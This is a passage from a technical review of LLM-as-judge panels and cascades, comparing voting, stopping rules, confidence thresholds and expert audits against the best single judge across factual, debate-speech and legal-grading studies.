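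A correction that uses features of the answers, such as length, can also change their order and remove biases that adding judges would not. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, once the model had accounted for the other features. Averaging the six would have kept that bias, but a correction fitted to human labels could reduce it in the strongest judge without using the others.

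## Using disagreement to call another judge or an expert

The combining rules so far assume that every judge has marked every item. An evaluator can instead use a cascade, in which one or two judges mark everything and another judge or a human expert sees only the items on which the first judges disagree or seem unsure.

### Weak judges first or the strong judge first

In a weak-first cascade, two weaker judges mark every item, and the strongest judge marks only the items on which they disagree. In the earlier example, the strongest judge is right 80% of the time, the other two are each right 70% of the time, and all three err independently. The two weaker judges then disagree on 42% of items, and the final verdicts are still right 82.6% of the time.

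Now suppose the cheap judges' errors correlate at 0.4 with each other but remain independent of the strong judge's. The cheap judges then disagree on only 25% of items, and the cascade's accuracy falls to 77.6%, below that of the strong judge alone. So if a cascade costs little because it rarely calls the strong judge, the reason may be that the two cheap judges make the same mistakes.

In a strong-first cascade, the strongest judge marks every item, and weaker judges also mark the items it is unsure about. This costs more than using the strongest judge alone, but it might be more accurate, because the weaker judges only have to do better on those items. Suppose the strong judge is right on 66 of the 75 items it is sure about and 14 of the other 25. If a weaker judge is right on 17 of those 25, using its marks there would raise the total from 80 to 83, however badly it does on the rest. The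 gain cannot exceed 11 items, because the weaker judge does not mark the 9 items the strong judge got wrong while sure.

### CLEV: a third judge only when two disagree

Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025), in *CLEV*, use a cascade to check models' answers to factual questions:

1. Two primary judges each read the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and say whether the model's answer is right.
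2. If they agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a third judge gives a verdict and the majority wins.

In an earlier version of the work, *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested the procedure on 7,500 answers from five models to 300 questions from each of five datasets. The primary judges were the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and the third judge was GPT-3.5. They used the majority verdict of three graduate students as the reference.

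With yes/no verdicts, the cascade gives the same result as a vote of all three judges, because a third vote cannot change a majority that two judges have already formed. The cascade therefore saves calls without adding accuracy. The order of the judges affects only the cost, so an evaluator can start with the two cheapest. With numerical scores, the results can differ, because a third score can change the average even when the first two are equal.

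Badshah and Sajjad nevertheless report some differences between the cascade and the full vote. The largest is on Mixtral's answers to TriviaQA, where kappa was 0.76 for the cascade and 0.90 for the full vote. They attribute such gaps to items that all three judges get wrong. The full vote would get those items wrong too, so the gap must have another cause, such as verdicts that changed between runs.

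The primary judges disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers, or 17.6%. The rate was 8% on HotpotQA and 36% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. The cascade made 16,318 calls in total, 27% fewer than the 22,500 that a full vote would need. Calls to the third judge fell by 82%, which matters more if the evaluator runs the first two judges locally and pays only for the third. The researchers' estimate of savings of "up to 95%" also covers only the third judge, on the answers with the least disagreement.

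In all 16 comparisons that report kappa, the cascade agreed with people more than the best of five single judges did, by 0.06 on average. This is a demanding test because the best judge was picked for each comparison using the same answers. The gain comes from the three-judge vote, since the cascade only reproduces that vote with fewer calls to judges.

In the published scores for 6,300 of the answers, Llama was wrong on 574 and Mistral on 650, but these two primary judges were both wrong on only 47. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 59. Voting worked so well here because their errors coincided slightly less often than chance, whereas the judges in the inference studies had error correlations of 0.3 to 0.4.

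A likely reason is that the judges had the correct answers, so they mostly made different mistakes. When the researchers withheld those answers, all four judges became too lenient. They accepted between 67% and 81% of Llama's answers to HotpotQA, while people accepted 56%. Without an answer key, an evaluator should expect more shared mistakes and less benefit from the vote.

### A rule for when to stop adding judges

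An evaluator can also use a labelled sample to decide in advance which judges are worth calling, and on which kinds of items. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, do this as follows:

1. Divide the labelled items into one part for fitting, one for validation and one for the final test.
2. For each pattern of verdicts that the current panel produces, find the average correct label in the fitting part. Use this average as the panel's prediction whenever the pattern recurs.
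3. For each judge not yet on the panel, measure how much adding it would reduce the squared error of the predictions in the validation part.
4. Add the judge with the largest reduction if that reduction exceeds a threshold, normally 0.005, and repeat. Otherwise stop.
5. Run the same search within each category of items, so that some judges mark only the categories where they help.

The categories must be known before the extra judge is called. They can come from a dataset's own labels or a classifier that needs little compute, but not from the human verdicts that the panel is supposed to predict.

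The method leaves out redundant judges because adding a copy of an existing panel member does not reduce the error. The researchers tested this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes many designed to mislead judges. When they added four exact copies of one judge to the pool, the selected panel stayed the same. A rule similar to Dawid–Skene counted the copies as separate evidence, and its squared error rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

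The main pool had six open-weight judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters and the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some tasks used fewer judges, and two added an automatic checker that counted as a tenth of a call. One of the baselines was a strong-first cascade, which ranked the judges by their results on the validation items and called the next one only while the prediction remained uncertain. The table gives squared error on the test items, where lower is better, with the average cost in calls in brackets:

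| | Best single judge | Strong-first cascade | Stopping rule | Regression on all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning (GSM8K) | 0.235 | 0.218 (2.8) | 0.214 (2.9) | 0.196 (6.1) |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.023 | 0.023 (1.1) | 0.010 (1.5) | 0.007 (6.1) |
| Safety (JailbreakBench) | 0.118 | 0.121 (1.4) | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.107 (7.0) |
| Misleading pairs (LLMBar) | 0.218 | 0.211 (2.5) | 0.188 (3.5) | 0.180 (7.0) |
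| RewardBench | 0.031 | 0.031 (1.0) | 0.029 (1.8) | 0.020 (7.0) |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.073 | 0.066 (1.7) | 0.068 (1.7) | 0.054 (5.0) |
| User preferences (Arena100K) | 0.232 | – | 0.232 (1.0) | 0.229 (7.0) |
| Summary ratings (SummEval) | 0.045 | – | 0.045 (1.0) | 0.045 (7.0) |

Consulting weaker judges when the strong one is unsure can reduce error, but not reliably. The strong-first cascade, which does this, had lower error than the best judge alone on three of the six tasks with reported results, almost the same error on two and slightly higher error on safety.

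The stopping rule did better than the cascade on five of the six. It was more accurate than the best single judge by 5.9 percentage points on mathematical reasoning, 5.1 on LLMBar, 1.8 on safety and 1.3 on code. The difference was less than half a point on MATH-500 and RewardBench. These comparisons are fair because the researchers chose the single judge on validation items and tested everything on separate ones. The safety result is uncertain because the error ranges across ten random splits overlap.

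Calling every judge and combining the verdicts by regression gave the lowest error in the table on every task, though often by very little. An evaluator who can afford all the calls, and has enough labels to fit the weights, may have no reason to stop early.

On Arena100K and SummEval, where the labels record people's preferences and ratings, the rule stopped after one judge. Even the regression on all seven judges reduced the error by less than 2%. The extra judges helped mainly on tasks with a more objective answer, so they may add little when the goal is to match expert taste.

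The LLMBar result also shows how much a single weaker judge can add. Raising the threshold to 0.02 cut the average number of calls from 3.5 to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.4%, compared with 68.2% for the best single judge. The two judges were probably DeepSeek V4 Flash and Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, because the method had put both on the panel in all ten splits at the lower threshold. Adding specialists for particular categories apparently brought no further benefit. But on mathematical reasoning, the higher threshold removed most of the gain, so an evaluator would have to choose the threshold for each task using validation items.

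The choice of judges was less stable than the results. With half as many labelled items, accuracy on LLMBar was about the same, but the selected combinations of judge and category overlapped with the original ones by only about a quarter. Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating the selection on several random splits and keeping the combinations that recur in at least half of the splits.

### Leaving uncertain items to people

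The last stage of a cascade can be a person. Alali and colleagues proposed this for disputed counterspeech items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to decide which items are safe to leave to the judges. The evaluator chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the judges give verdicts only where they are confident enough to meet it.

Deciding when to call another judge or an expert requires a useful measure of confidence, and the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict is often a poor one. On the AlpacaEval dataset, Mistral 7B's probabilities were no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Jung and colleagues instead ask the judge to compare each pair of answers five times, each time with example verdicts from a different human annotator in the prompt, and average the probabilities. A verdict that changes with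 the examples gets low confidence. This method reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.374 to 0.075 for Mistral 7B and from 0.217 to 0.095 for GPT-4.

The evaluator then uses a few hundred human-labelled items to set the confidence threshold:

1. Start with a very strict threshold and find the *n* labelled items on which the judge's confidence exceeds it.
2. Count the number *k* of those items on which the judge disagrees with people.
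3. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate *R* that is still plausible given that count.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the plausible rate exceeds the permitted one.

The third step uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of disagreements among *n* items:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk of missing the target. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%. With 200 confident items and a permitted disagreement rate of 15%, the judge can disagree with people on at most 23 items, or 11.5%. The margin between 11.5% and 15% allows for chance variation in the labelled sample. A threshold chosen without this margin would miss the target about half the time.

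The full cascade runs from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, each with its own threshold. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the item gets no verdict. The researchers repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Task and target | Items judged (%) | Items left unjudged (%) | Runs that met the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | 55.7 | 44.3 | 90.8 |
| Chat answers, 85% agreement | 63.2 | 36.8 | 91.0 |
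| Chat answers, 80% agreement | 77.6 | 22.4 | 90.5 |
| Chat answers, 80% agreement, without GPT-4 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 90.8 |

At the 85% agreement target, the cascade agreed with people on 85.8% of the chat answers it judged, but it skipped the hardest ones, so this is not an improvement over GPT-4's agreement of about 78% on all the answers. To equal GPT-4 over the whole set, the evaluator handling the skipped answers would need to agree with people on 66% of them. If people labelled the skipped answers and their labels counted as correct, overall agreement would reach 91%, but they would have to label more than a third of the set.

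The weaker judges helped most clearly by lowering the cost. At the 85% target, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. At the 80% target, a cheaper version of the cascade cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 throughout, and the version without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much. It is less clear whether the weaker judges let the cascade judge more items. With a threshold that had no safety margin, GPT-4 alone judged 60.9% of the chat answers at the 85% target, close to the cascade's 63.2%, but it met the target in only 54% of runs. The researchers do not report results for GPT-4 alone with the safer threshold.

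People also found the unjudged items harder. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels for each chat item, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on unjudged items, compared with 90.2% on judged ones. One expert's label may therefore not be enough to settle an unjudged item.

### Mistakes that never reach an expert

Cascades don't correct mistakes that the judges share and are confident about. In the earlier example of 100 items, the 12 mistakes that both judges made would remain even if a perfect expert settled every disagreement. A confidence threshold has the same limit, since a target of 85% allows up to 15% of the confident verdicts to be wrong.

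How often judges are wrong when they agree varies widely. In Badshah and Sajjad's data, the two primary judges were wrong on 0.9% of the answers they agreed on, while about 9% of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's hardest dataset were wrong. With the same error rates but Kohli's error correlation of 0.39, Badshah and Sajjad's judges would have shared about 270 mistakes instead of 47 and disagreed on about 680 answers instead of 1,130. The cascade would have cost less and looked more reliable while missing almost six times as many errors.

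An evaluator can estimate the hidden mistakes by asking an expert to label a random sample of the unanimous items. Suppose two judges mark 1,000 answers and agree on 800. An expert settles the 200 disagreements, then labels 100 randomly chosen answers from the 800 and finds that the judges were wrong on 6:

| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on unanimous items | 6% | 2.2% to 12.6% |
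| Mistakes among the 700 unanimous items not checked | 42 | 16 to 88 |
| Accuracy of all 1,000 final verdicts | 95.8% | 91.2% to 98.4% |

Without the audit, the evaluator would have no evidence about 800 of the 1,000 verdicts. Finding no mistakes in the sample would not prove that there are none. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would have to check about 300 items and find no mistakes.

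The sample has to be random. An expert who picks answers that look suspicious may find more mistakes, but the evaluator cannot apply the error rate from those answers to the others. The expert should also label the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, which could influence the labels.

If one kind of verdict is more doubtful than the others, the evaluator can check a larger share of those verdicts and then weight each kind by its share of all verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, for example, more than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so unanimous acceptances needed most of the checking.

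Expert labels usually correct more mistakes on items where the judges disagree than on items where they agree. In the 100-item example, the stronger judge was wrong on 31% of the disagreements and 16% of the agreements. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the expert's time on disagreements and leave enough for a random audit. If the audit shows that mistakes are concentrated in one kind of item, such as long answers, the evaluator can send all items of that kind to the expert, even when the judges agree.

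## Tests of panels against the best single judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the language-model company Cohere, did much to popularize panels of LLM judges. Its panel of three small judges agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. GPT-4 was then the usual judge, but it was not the best single judge in these tests, and on most of the tasks it was the worst.

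### Three small judges against GPT-4

The panel consisted of the open-weight Command R (35 billion parameters) and two closed models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each judge read the question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and said whether the model was right. The majority verdict counted. Cohere's own annotators did the same task and supplied the human reference. The paper lists every judge separately, so a reader can calculate the lift:

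| Kappa with people | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Panel minus GPT-4 | +0.136 | +0.065 | +0.037 |
| Panel minus best single judge | +0.014 | +0.004 | −0.006 |

The panel's lead almost disappears when it is compared with the best single judge, Haiku, instead of GPT-4. Across the three datasets, the panel's average kappa was 0.845 and Haiku's was 0.839, and using Haiku alone would have meant paying for one judge instead of three. The kappas are reported without margins of error, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

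GPT-4 also did badly partly because of its prompt. On Natural Questions, its agreement with people was lower than that of a simple program that checks whether the correct answer appears in the text (kappa of 0.627 against 0.651). Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725, which removed about 70% of the panel's lead. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a fair comparison would need a prompt tuned for each judge.

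In a second test, the judges compared models' replies to 500 difficult user requests, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking of models against the public Chatbot Arena ranking, which comes from users' votes. On Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the right order, the panel scored 0.778, GPT-3.5 0.730, Haiku 0.722, Command R 0.676 and GPT-4 0.667. The panel's lead of 0.048 over GPT-3.5, the best single judge, is its largest, but it rests on very few models. If the ranking covered the nine models that the paper describes, there were 36 pairs, and the panel put one more of them in the right order than Haiku did.

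The panel had a clearer advantage in scoring different models evenly. On harder questions that require several facts, Verga and colleagues compared each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the human estimate. The gap between the two varied least from model to model with the panel, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and most with GPT-3.5, at 6.1. On one of the two datasets, every model that also served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself. A panel can therefore be worth its cost for comparing models from several families, even when it is no better than Haiku at marking single answers.

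### Voting and debate among small open-weight judges

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger test of the same kind of task, found almost no gain from panels over the best single judge. It used 16 open-weight judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge received the correct answers and gave 64,824 verdicts. These were checked against the verdicts of a program that compared each final answer with the answer key, so the test measures accuracy, not agreement with people.

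The researchers tried all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five most accurate judges. The best jury (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) was right on 89.61% of items, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. The 0.06-point gain is about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, and it may partly reflect luck, because the best jury was chosen using its results on the test items. The worst jury scored 88.82%, which is 0.73 points below Phi-4.

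If the three members of the best jury had erred independently, their majority would have been right on 96.8% of items. They must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes. Some of these may be errors in the reference, because when a program misreads an unusually formatted answer, every judge that reads it correctly is marked wrong. The judges also all did poorly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where even the top models were right on only 76% to 80% of items.

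Laddha and colleagues also let the judges argue. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then read and criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Some debates used different models, and others used three copies of one model with different amounts of randomness:

| Debate | Accuracy (%) | Strongest participant alone (%) | Change (points) |
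|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92 | 87.61 | −0.69 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04 | 87.81 | −0.77 |
| Best debate between different models | 84.52 | 87.81 | −3.29 |

According to the researchers, a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident judge with the wrong verdict can talk another out of the right one. In a vote, that judge would have controlled only its own verdict. The result applies to this debate procedure and to right-or-wrong marking. Debate could still help with open-ended questions of quality, where one judge may point out something the others overlooked.

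### Scoring debate speeches

Judgments of persuasive writing can't be checked against an answer key. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had models score 631 opening speeches for debates on public issues, such as whether to subsidise higher education. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech. The annotators were not debating experts, so their ratings are a human reference rather than an expert one, but an average of 15 ratings contains little noise from any one person.

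The researchers grouped their judges by rank correlation with the average human score and pooled each group. The weak group, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.5, consisted of GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Pooling these three improved the correlation by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Pooling the strong group, which contained every judge above 0.5, had no effect.

The gain is of limited use to anyone with access to a strong judge. If the best weak judge was below 0.5, adding 5 points leaves the weak panel below 0.55, and every strong judge was already above 0.5. The study did not add the weak judges to a strong one, so it does not show whether they would improve on the strong judge alone.

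The strong panel may have gained nothing because its judges tended to make the same errors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, an average score of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Other strong judges scored similarly. They mostly exaggerated the gap between human and machine writing in the same direction, and averaging cannot correct that. Sternlicht and colleagues give no margin of error for either panel, and they grouped the judges using the same speeches they later tested the panels on.

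### Testing a panel against legal experts

Legal grading is a better test of expert judgment, because qualified lawyers supply the reference and a good answer can reach its conclusion in more than one way. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich for *LEXAM*. They marked models' long answers with GPT-4o and two open-weight judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge compared the answer with the professor's reference answer, and the lowest of the three scores became the final score.

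Three legal experts, all with a Swiss master's degree in law and a doctorate finished or in progress, independently scored 50 of the answers from 0 to 10. On average, two experts' scores differed by 1.95 points, with a correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49. The researchers then used the alternative annotator test, a procedure for deciding whether a judge can stand in for a human rater:

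1. Set one expert aside and average the other two experts' scores for each answer.
2. See whether the judge or the set-aside expert is closer to that average. The closer one wins the answer.
3. Test whether the judge wins significantly more than half of the answers.
4. Repeat this with each expert set aside, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
5. Pass the judge if it significantly beats at least half of the experts.

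Suppose three experts score an answer 5, 7 and 8, and the panel scores it 7. If we set aside the first expert's score, the other two average 7.5. The first expert's score is 2.5 points from that average and the panel's is 0.5 points from it, so the panel wins. Evaluators using this test can give the judge an advantage because it costs less than a person, but Fan and colleagues gave it none.

The panel beat the three experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers respectively, and each result is significant. This is good evidence that the panel could replace one of these experts for this kind of marking. The comparison is also fair in that the panel and the expert are judged against the same reference.

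However, the test is weak evidence on whether the panel is better than one of its members. Suppose the experts' scores differ from an answer's true quality only through independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. A perfect judge would then win only about 70% of the answers, because the average of the other two experts is imprecise. The panel won 68% to 74%, so a better judge could hardly have scored higher. With 50 answers, each of these percentages is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, which could hide any realistic difference between the panel and GPT-4o.

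A judge can also do well in this test by grading with average severity. The experts' weighted kappa was well below their correlation, which suggests that they differed in severity or in their use of the scale. A harsh expert's scores will be far from the other two experts' scores on most answers, and a judge of average severity will beat that expert without understanding the law any better.

The only single judges that consistently beat the experts were closed models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1. The lower of the two scores from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 also beat the experts, though each model apparently fell short on its own. Because both models are open-weight, this result matters to an evaluator who cannot send documents to an outside company.

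Fan and colleagues report that taking the lowest score from any judge consistently improved their panels. One likely reason is that it corrects for leniency, since GPT-4o was the most generous of four judges they compared in detail. It also limits favouritism, because a judge that overrates answers from its own model family cannot raise the final score when another judge gives a lower one. An evaluator could also correct for GPT-4o's leniency by subtracting a constant from its scores, which would be worth trying before paying for two more judges.

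### German law examinations

The most informative legal test compares panels with single judges directly. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade German students' solutions to two legal cases on the national scale from 0 to 18. Research assistants with legal expertise had graded the 71 take-home criminal-law solutions, which averaged about 6,600 words. The lecturer who wrote the public-law mock exam had graded its 16 solutions.

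The researchers built two panels of three open-weight judges. The large panel contained Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B. The small panel contained GPT-OSS 20B and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next 80B and Qwen3 30B. For each solution they took either the median or the lowest of the three grades. The figures below are weighted kappas with the expert grades, averaged over three runs, when the judges had both a marking guide and a sample solution:

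| | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Small panel, best member | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Small panel, median | 0.365 | 0.767 |
| Small panel, lowest grade | 0.488 | 0.829 |
| Large panel, best member | 0.453 | 0.790 |
| Large panel, median | 0.467 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.565 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.599 | 0.911 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 0.15" is the small panel's improvement over its own best member in criminal law, from 0.336 to 0.488. GPT-5 alone was better than every panel in both subjects. In public law, GPT-5 also matched the best agreement between human graders (0.911), which left little room for a panel to show an improvement.

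An evaluator who must keep exam papers on local machines cannot use GPT-5, so the relevant comparison is between the panels and the best open-weight judge. In criminal law, that judge was Qwen3 235B, a member of the large panel. Its kappa was 0.453, so the small panel beat it by 0.035, not 0.15. In public law, the large panel beat the best open-weight judge by 0.091.

Most of the 0.15 gain came from using the panel's lowest grade instead of its median, which gained the small panel only 0.029 in criminal law. The lowest grade probably did better because open-weight judges tended to be too generous. The large panel's median was at least two points too high on 54% of the criminal-law solutions, compared with 34% for the small panel's lowest grade and 28% for GPT-5. Weighted kappa penalises such errors heavily, so subtracting a point or two from the best member's grades might have produced much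 of the same gain. Al Zubaer and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that future work account for the judges' calibration.

The gain also depended on what the judges had to work with:

| Lift over the panel's best member | Marking guide only | Sample solution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small panel, lowest grade, criminal law | +0.013 | −0.055 | +0.152 |
| Small panel, lowest grade, public law | −0.018 | +0.135 | +0.040 |
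| Small panel, median, criminal law | −0.027 | −0.012 | +0.029 |
| Small panel, median, public law | +0.036 | +0.040 | −0.022 |
| Large panel, median, criminal law | +0.019 | −0.016 | +0.014 |
| Large panel, median, public law | +0.031 | −0.106 | +0.091 |

Panels did best with both documents, gaining in five of the six rows. But the figures vary so much that chance must explain part of the pattern. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, the 95% range is roughly 0.68 to 0.96 for the large panel's 0.881 on 16 solutions, and about 0.29 to 0.65 for the small panel's 0.488 on 71 solutions. Comparing judges on the same solutions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 is still indistinguishable from zero.

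The largest gain is the best of 32 comparisons (two panels, two ways of combining grades, four prompts and two subjects), and the researchers chose the panel members by their results on these same solutions. This selection favors the panels, but the baseline has a similar advantage because it is the member that happened to score highest on the test items. The two effects partly offset each other.

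Better instructions helped far more than extra judges did. With a minimal prompt, Mistral Large 3 had a kappa of 0.113 in public law. Adding the marking guide raised this to 0.709, and adding the sample solution too raised it to 0.790. In criminal law, the guide alone raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.309 to 0.557. A newer model still needs testing, since GPT-5.1 reached only 0.086 in criminal law with both documents.

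### Panels without a single-judge baseline

*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of German legal writing by the group that ran the German examination study, cites that study and LEXam as grounds for using its own panel. It correctly describes the gain of 0.15 in one passage as a gain over the panel's best member, but elsewhere describes it as a gain over any single model, which GPT-5's results contradict.

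The new benchmark takes the median score from three open-weight judges (GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.6 35B and DeepSeek V4 Flash). When the researchers checked the ends of the scale, the panel gave full marks to all 81 reference solutions and zero to solutions copied from a different case. These checks are easy because each judge is given the reference solution. They do not show how well the panel distinguishes a mediocre answer from a good one, and that part of the scale has not been checked against expert marks.

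The judges differed greatly in severity. Qwen3.6 gave the highest average score to 26 of the 32 models that wrote essays, and DeepSeek gave the lowest to 25. GPT-OSS was therefore usually in the middle, and the panel's average was within about 2.5 points of GPT-OSS's for nearly every model. The main exceptions were the two strongest models and GPT-OSS itself, which scored its own essays 6.6 points higher than the panel did. As with Verga and colleagues' panel, the extra judges seem most useful for limiting favouritism.

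Even expert marks would be an uncertain standard. *GPBAM* cites a study in which many people marked the same law exam answers. The harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 0 to 18 scale. If the reference is a single examiner's mark, a panel could move closer to the view of examiners in general without its measured agreement rising.

*AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel for a different purpose, to label how AI agents respond to risk. The benchmark stops an agent just before a risky action, such as shutting down a computer that others depend on, and asks it what to do next. Three judges vote on whether the agent noticed the risk, what kind of action it chose, and whether that action was safe. The researchers validated the panel's labels against human annotations, so they measured agreement with people as well as consistency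 between judges. This validation doesn't show whether the panel improves on its best member, which might have agreed with people just as well.

Shang and colleagues leave items without a majority out of their main results. Three valid votes always produce a majority when the only labels are safe and unsafe, but three judges can each choose a different label when rating the four levels of risk awareness or the six kinds of action. The items left out are likely to be the hard ones, so a panel's agreement with people on the remaining items can look better than a single judge's agreement on all items. A fair comparison would score both on the same items.

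### The results side by side

The table combines these tests with the main ones from earlier sections. "Yes" in the last column means the panel added weaker open-weight judges to a stronger closed one. "Mixed" means the panel combined open and closed judges, but no closed judge was clearly the strongest.

| Test | Reference | Lift over best single judge | Weaker open judges added to stronger closed one? |
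|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, short answers | Human | −0.006 to +0.014 kappa | Yes, on two of three datasets |
| Verga and colleagues, ranking models | Users' votes | +0.048 Kendall's tau | Yes |
| Laddha and colleagues, best of ten juries | Answer key | +0.06 points | No |
| Sternlicht and colleagues, weak judges | Human | About +5 points | Mixed |
| Sternlicht and colleagues, strong judges | Human | None | Mixed |
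| Fan and colleagues, law exams | Expert | Test compares panel with experts | Yes |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, large panel, median | Expert | +0.014 and +0.091 kappa | No |
| Al Zubaer and colleagues, small panel, lowest grade | Expert | +0.152 and +0.040 kappa | No |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, inference | Crowd | −6.5 to +0.2 points | Yes, on SNLI (−6.5) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, cultural questions | Human | About 0 to +0.09 correlation | Mixed |
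| Badshah and Sajjad, factual answers | Human | +0.06 kappa on average | Mixed |
| Turkmen and colleagues, medical questions | Answer key | About +0.6 points | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, selected panels | Various | 0 to +5.9 points | No |
| German counselling study | Expert | +0.075 correlation | No |

The baseline for each of Al Zubaer and colleagues' two legal panels is the panel's own best member. The two figures are for criminal and public law. The text of the debate-speech study does not specify which single judge its 5 points refer to, although the study shows each panel beside its members.

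Positive results are common, but few of them show whether adding weaker open-weight judges to a stronger closed one improves on the stronger judge alone. Where the effect of that addition is known, it ranges from a loss of 6.5 points to small gains. The most convincing gain is the 0.6 points that Turkmen and colleagues found, because they chose the panel's members on separate items from those used to test it. However, they scored the panel against an answer key rather than expert judgments.

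No test in the table both adds weaker open-weight judges to a stronger one and measures the gain against expert labels. Al Zubaer and colleagues could come close to such a test without running any model again, because they have grades from GPT-5 and all six open-weight panel members for the same 87 solutions. They could fit a weighted combination of these grades on some of the solutions and test it on the rest. With so few solutions, they could detect only a large gain.

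### Why the results differ

The type of task only partly explains when panels beat the best single judge. When judges marked factual answers against a key, pooling their verdicts produced a useful gain in Badshah and Sajjad's test, almost none in Verga and colleagues' test, and 0.06 points in the much larger SLMJury test. Results are just as mixed for tasks without a key. Pooling helped weak judges of speeches but not strong ones, and in Mukherjee and colleagues' data it helped with judging unsupported claims but apparently not with judging how natural the language sounded.

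The gap in strength between the judges is a better guide. In the tests by Verga and by Al Zubaer and their colleagues, every panel had three members with equal influence, and both papers give each member's kappa. The table shows how far the best member was ahead of the average of the other two, using the majority vote or the median:

| Panel | Best member's lead | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Large legal panel, public law | 0.004 | +0.091 |
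| Short answers, Natural Questions | 0.019 | +0.014 |
| Short answers, TriviaQA | 0.026 | +0.004 |
| Small legal panel, criminal law | 0.042 | +0.029 |
| Short answers, HotpotQA | 0.049 | −0.006 |
| Large legal panel, criminal law | 0.141 | +0.014 |
| Small legal panel, public law | 0.180 | −0.022 |

Within each study, the panel's gain shrinks steadily as its best member's lead grows. This is expected when every judge has equal influence. Kohli's result on SNLI also fits, since Claude was well ahead of the panel and the vote lost 6.5 points.

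Part of this pattern is arithmetic, however, because any luck that raises the best judge's score both increases its lead and reduces the panel's lift. Seven panels, two of them tested on only 16 solutions, are also too few to establish how large a lead is too large.

Judges of similar strength can still gain little from pooling. The members of the best SLMJury jury were within 0.8 points of one another, but pooling gained them almost nothing because they mostly made the same mistakes. Weak judges of similar ability may gain more because more of their errors are random, and random errors cancel. That would explain the debate-speech result, although the study did not measure how the judges' errors were related.

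The information given to judges matters mainly because it improves each judge. The legal panels gained most consistently when their members had both a marking guide and a sample solution. With a minimal prompt, most open-weight judges graded almost at random, and combining such grades achieves little. But the judges in SLMJury and in Verga and colleagues' tests also had the correct answer, so good information does not guarantee that a panel will beat the best single judge. It can even leave less room for improvement by bringing the best judge close to the human ceiling.

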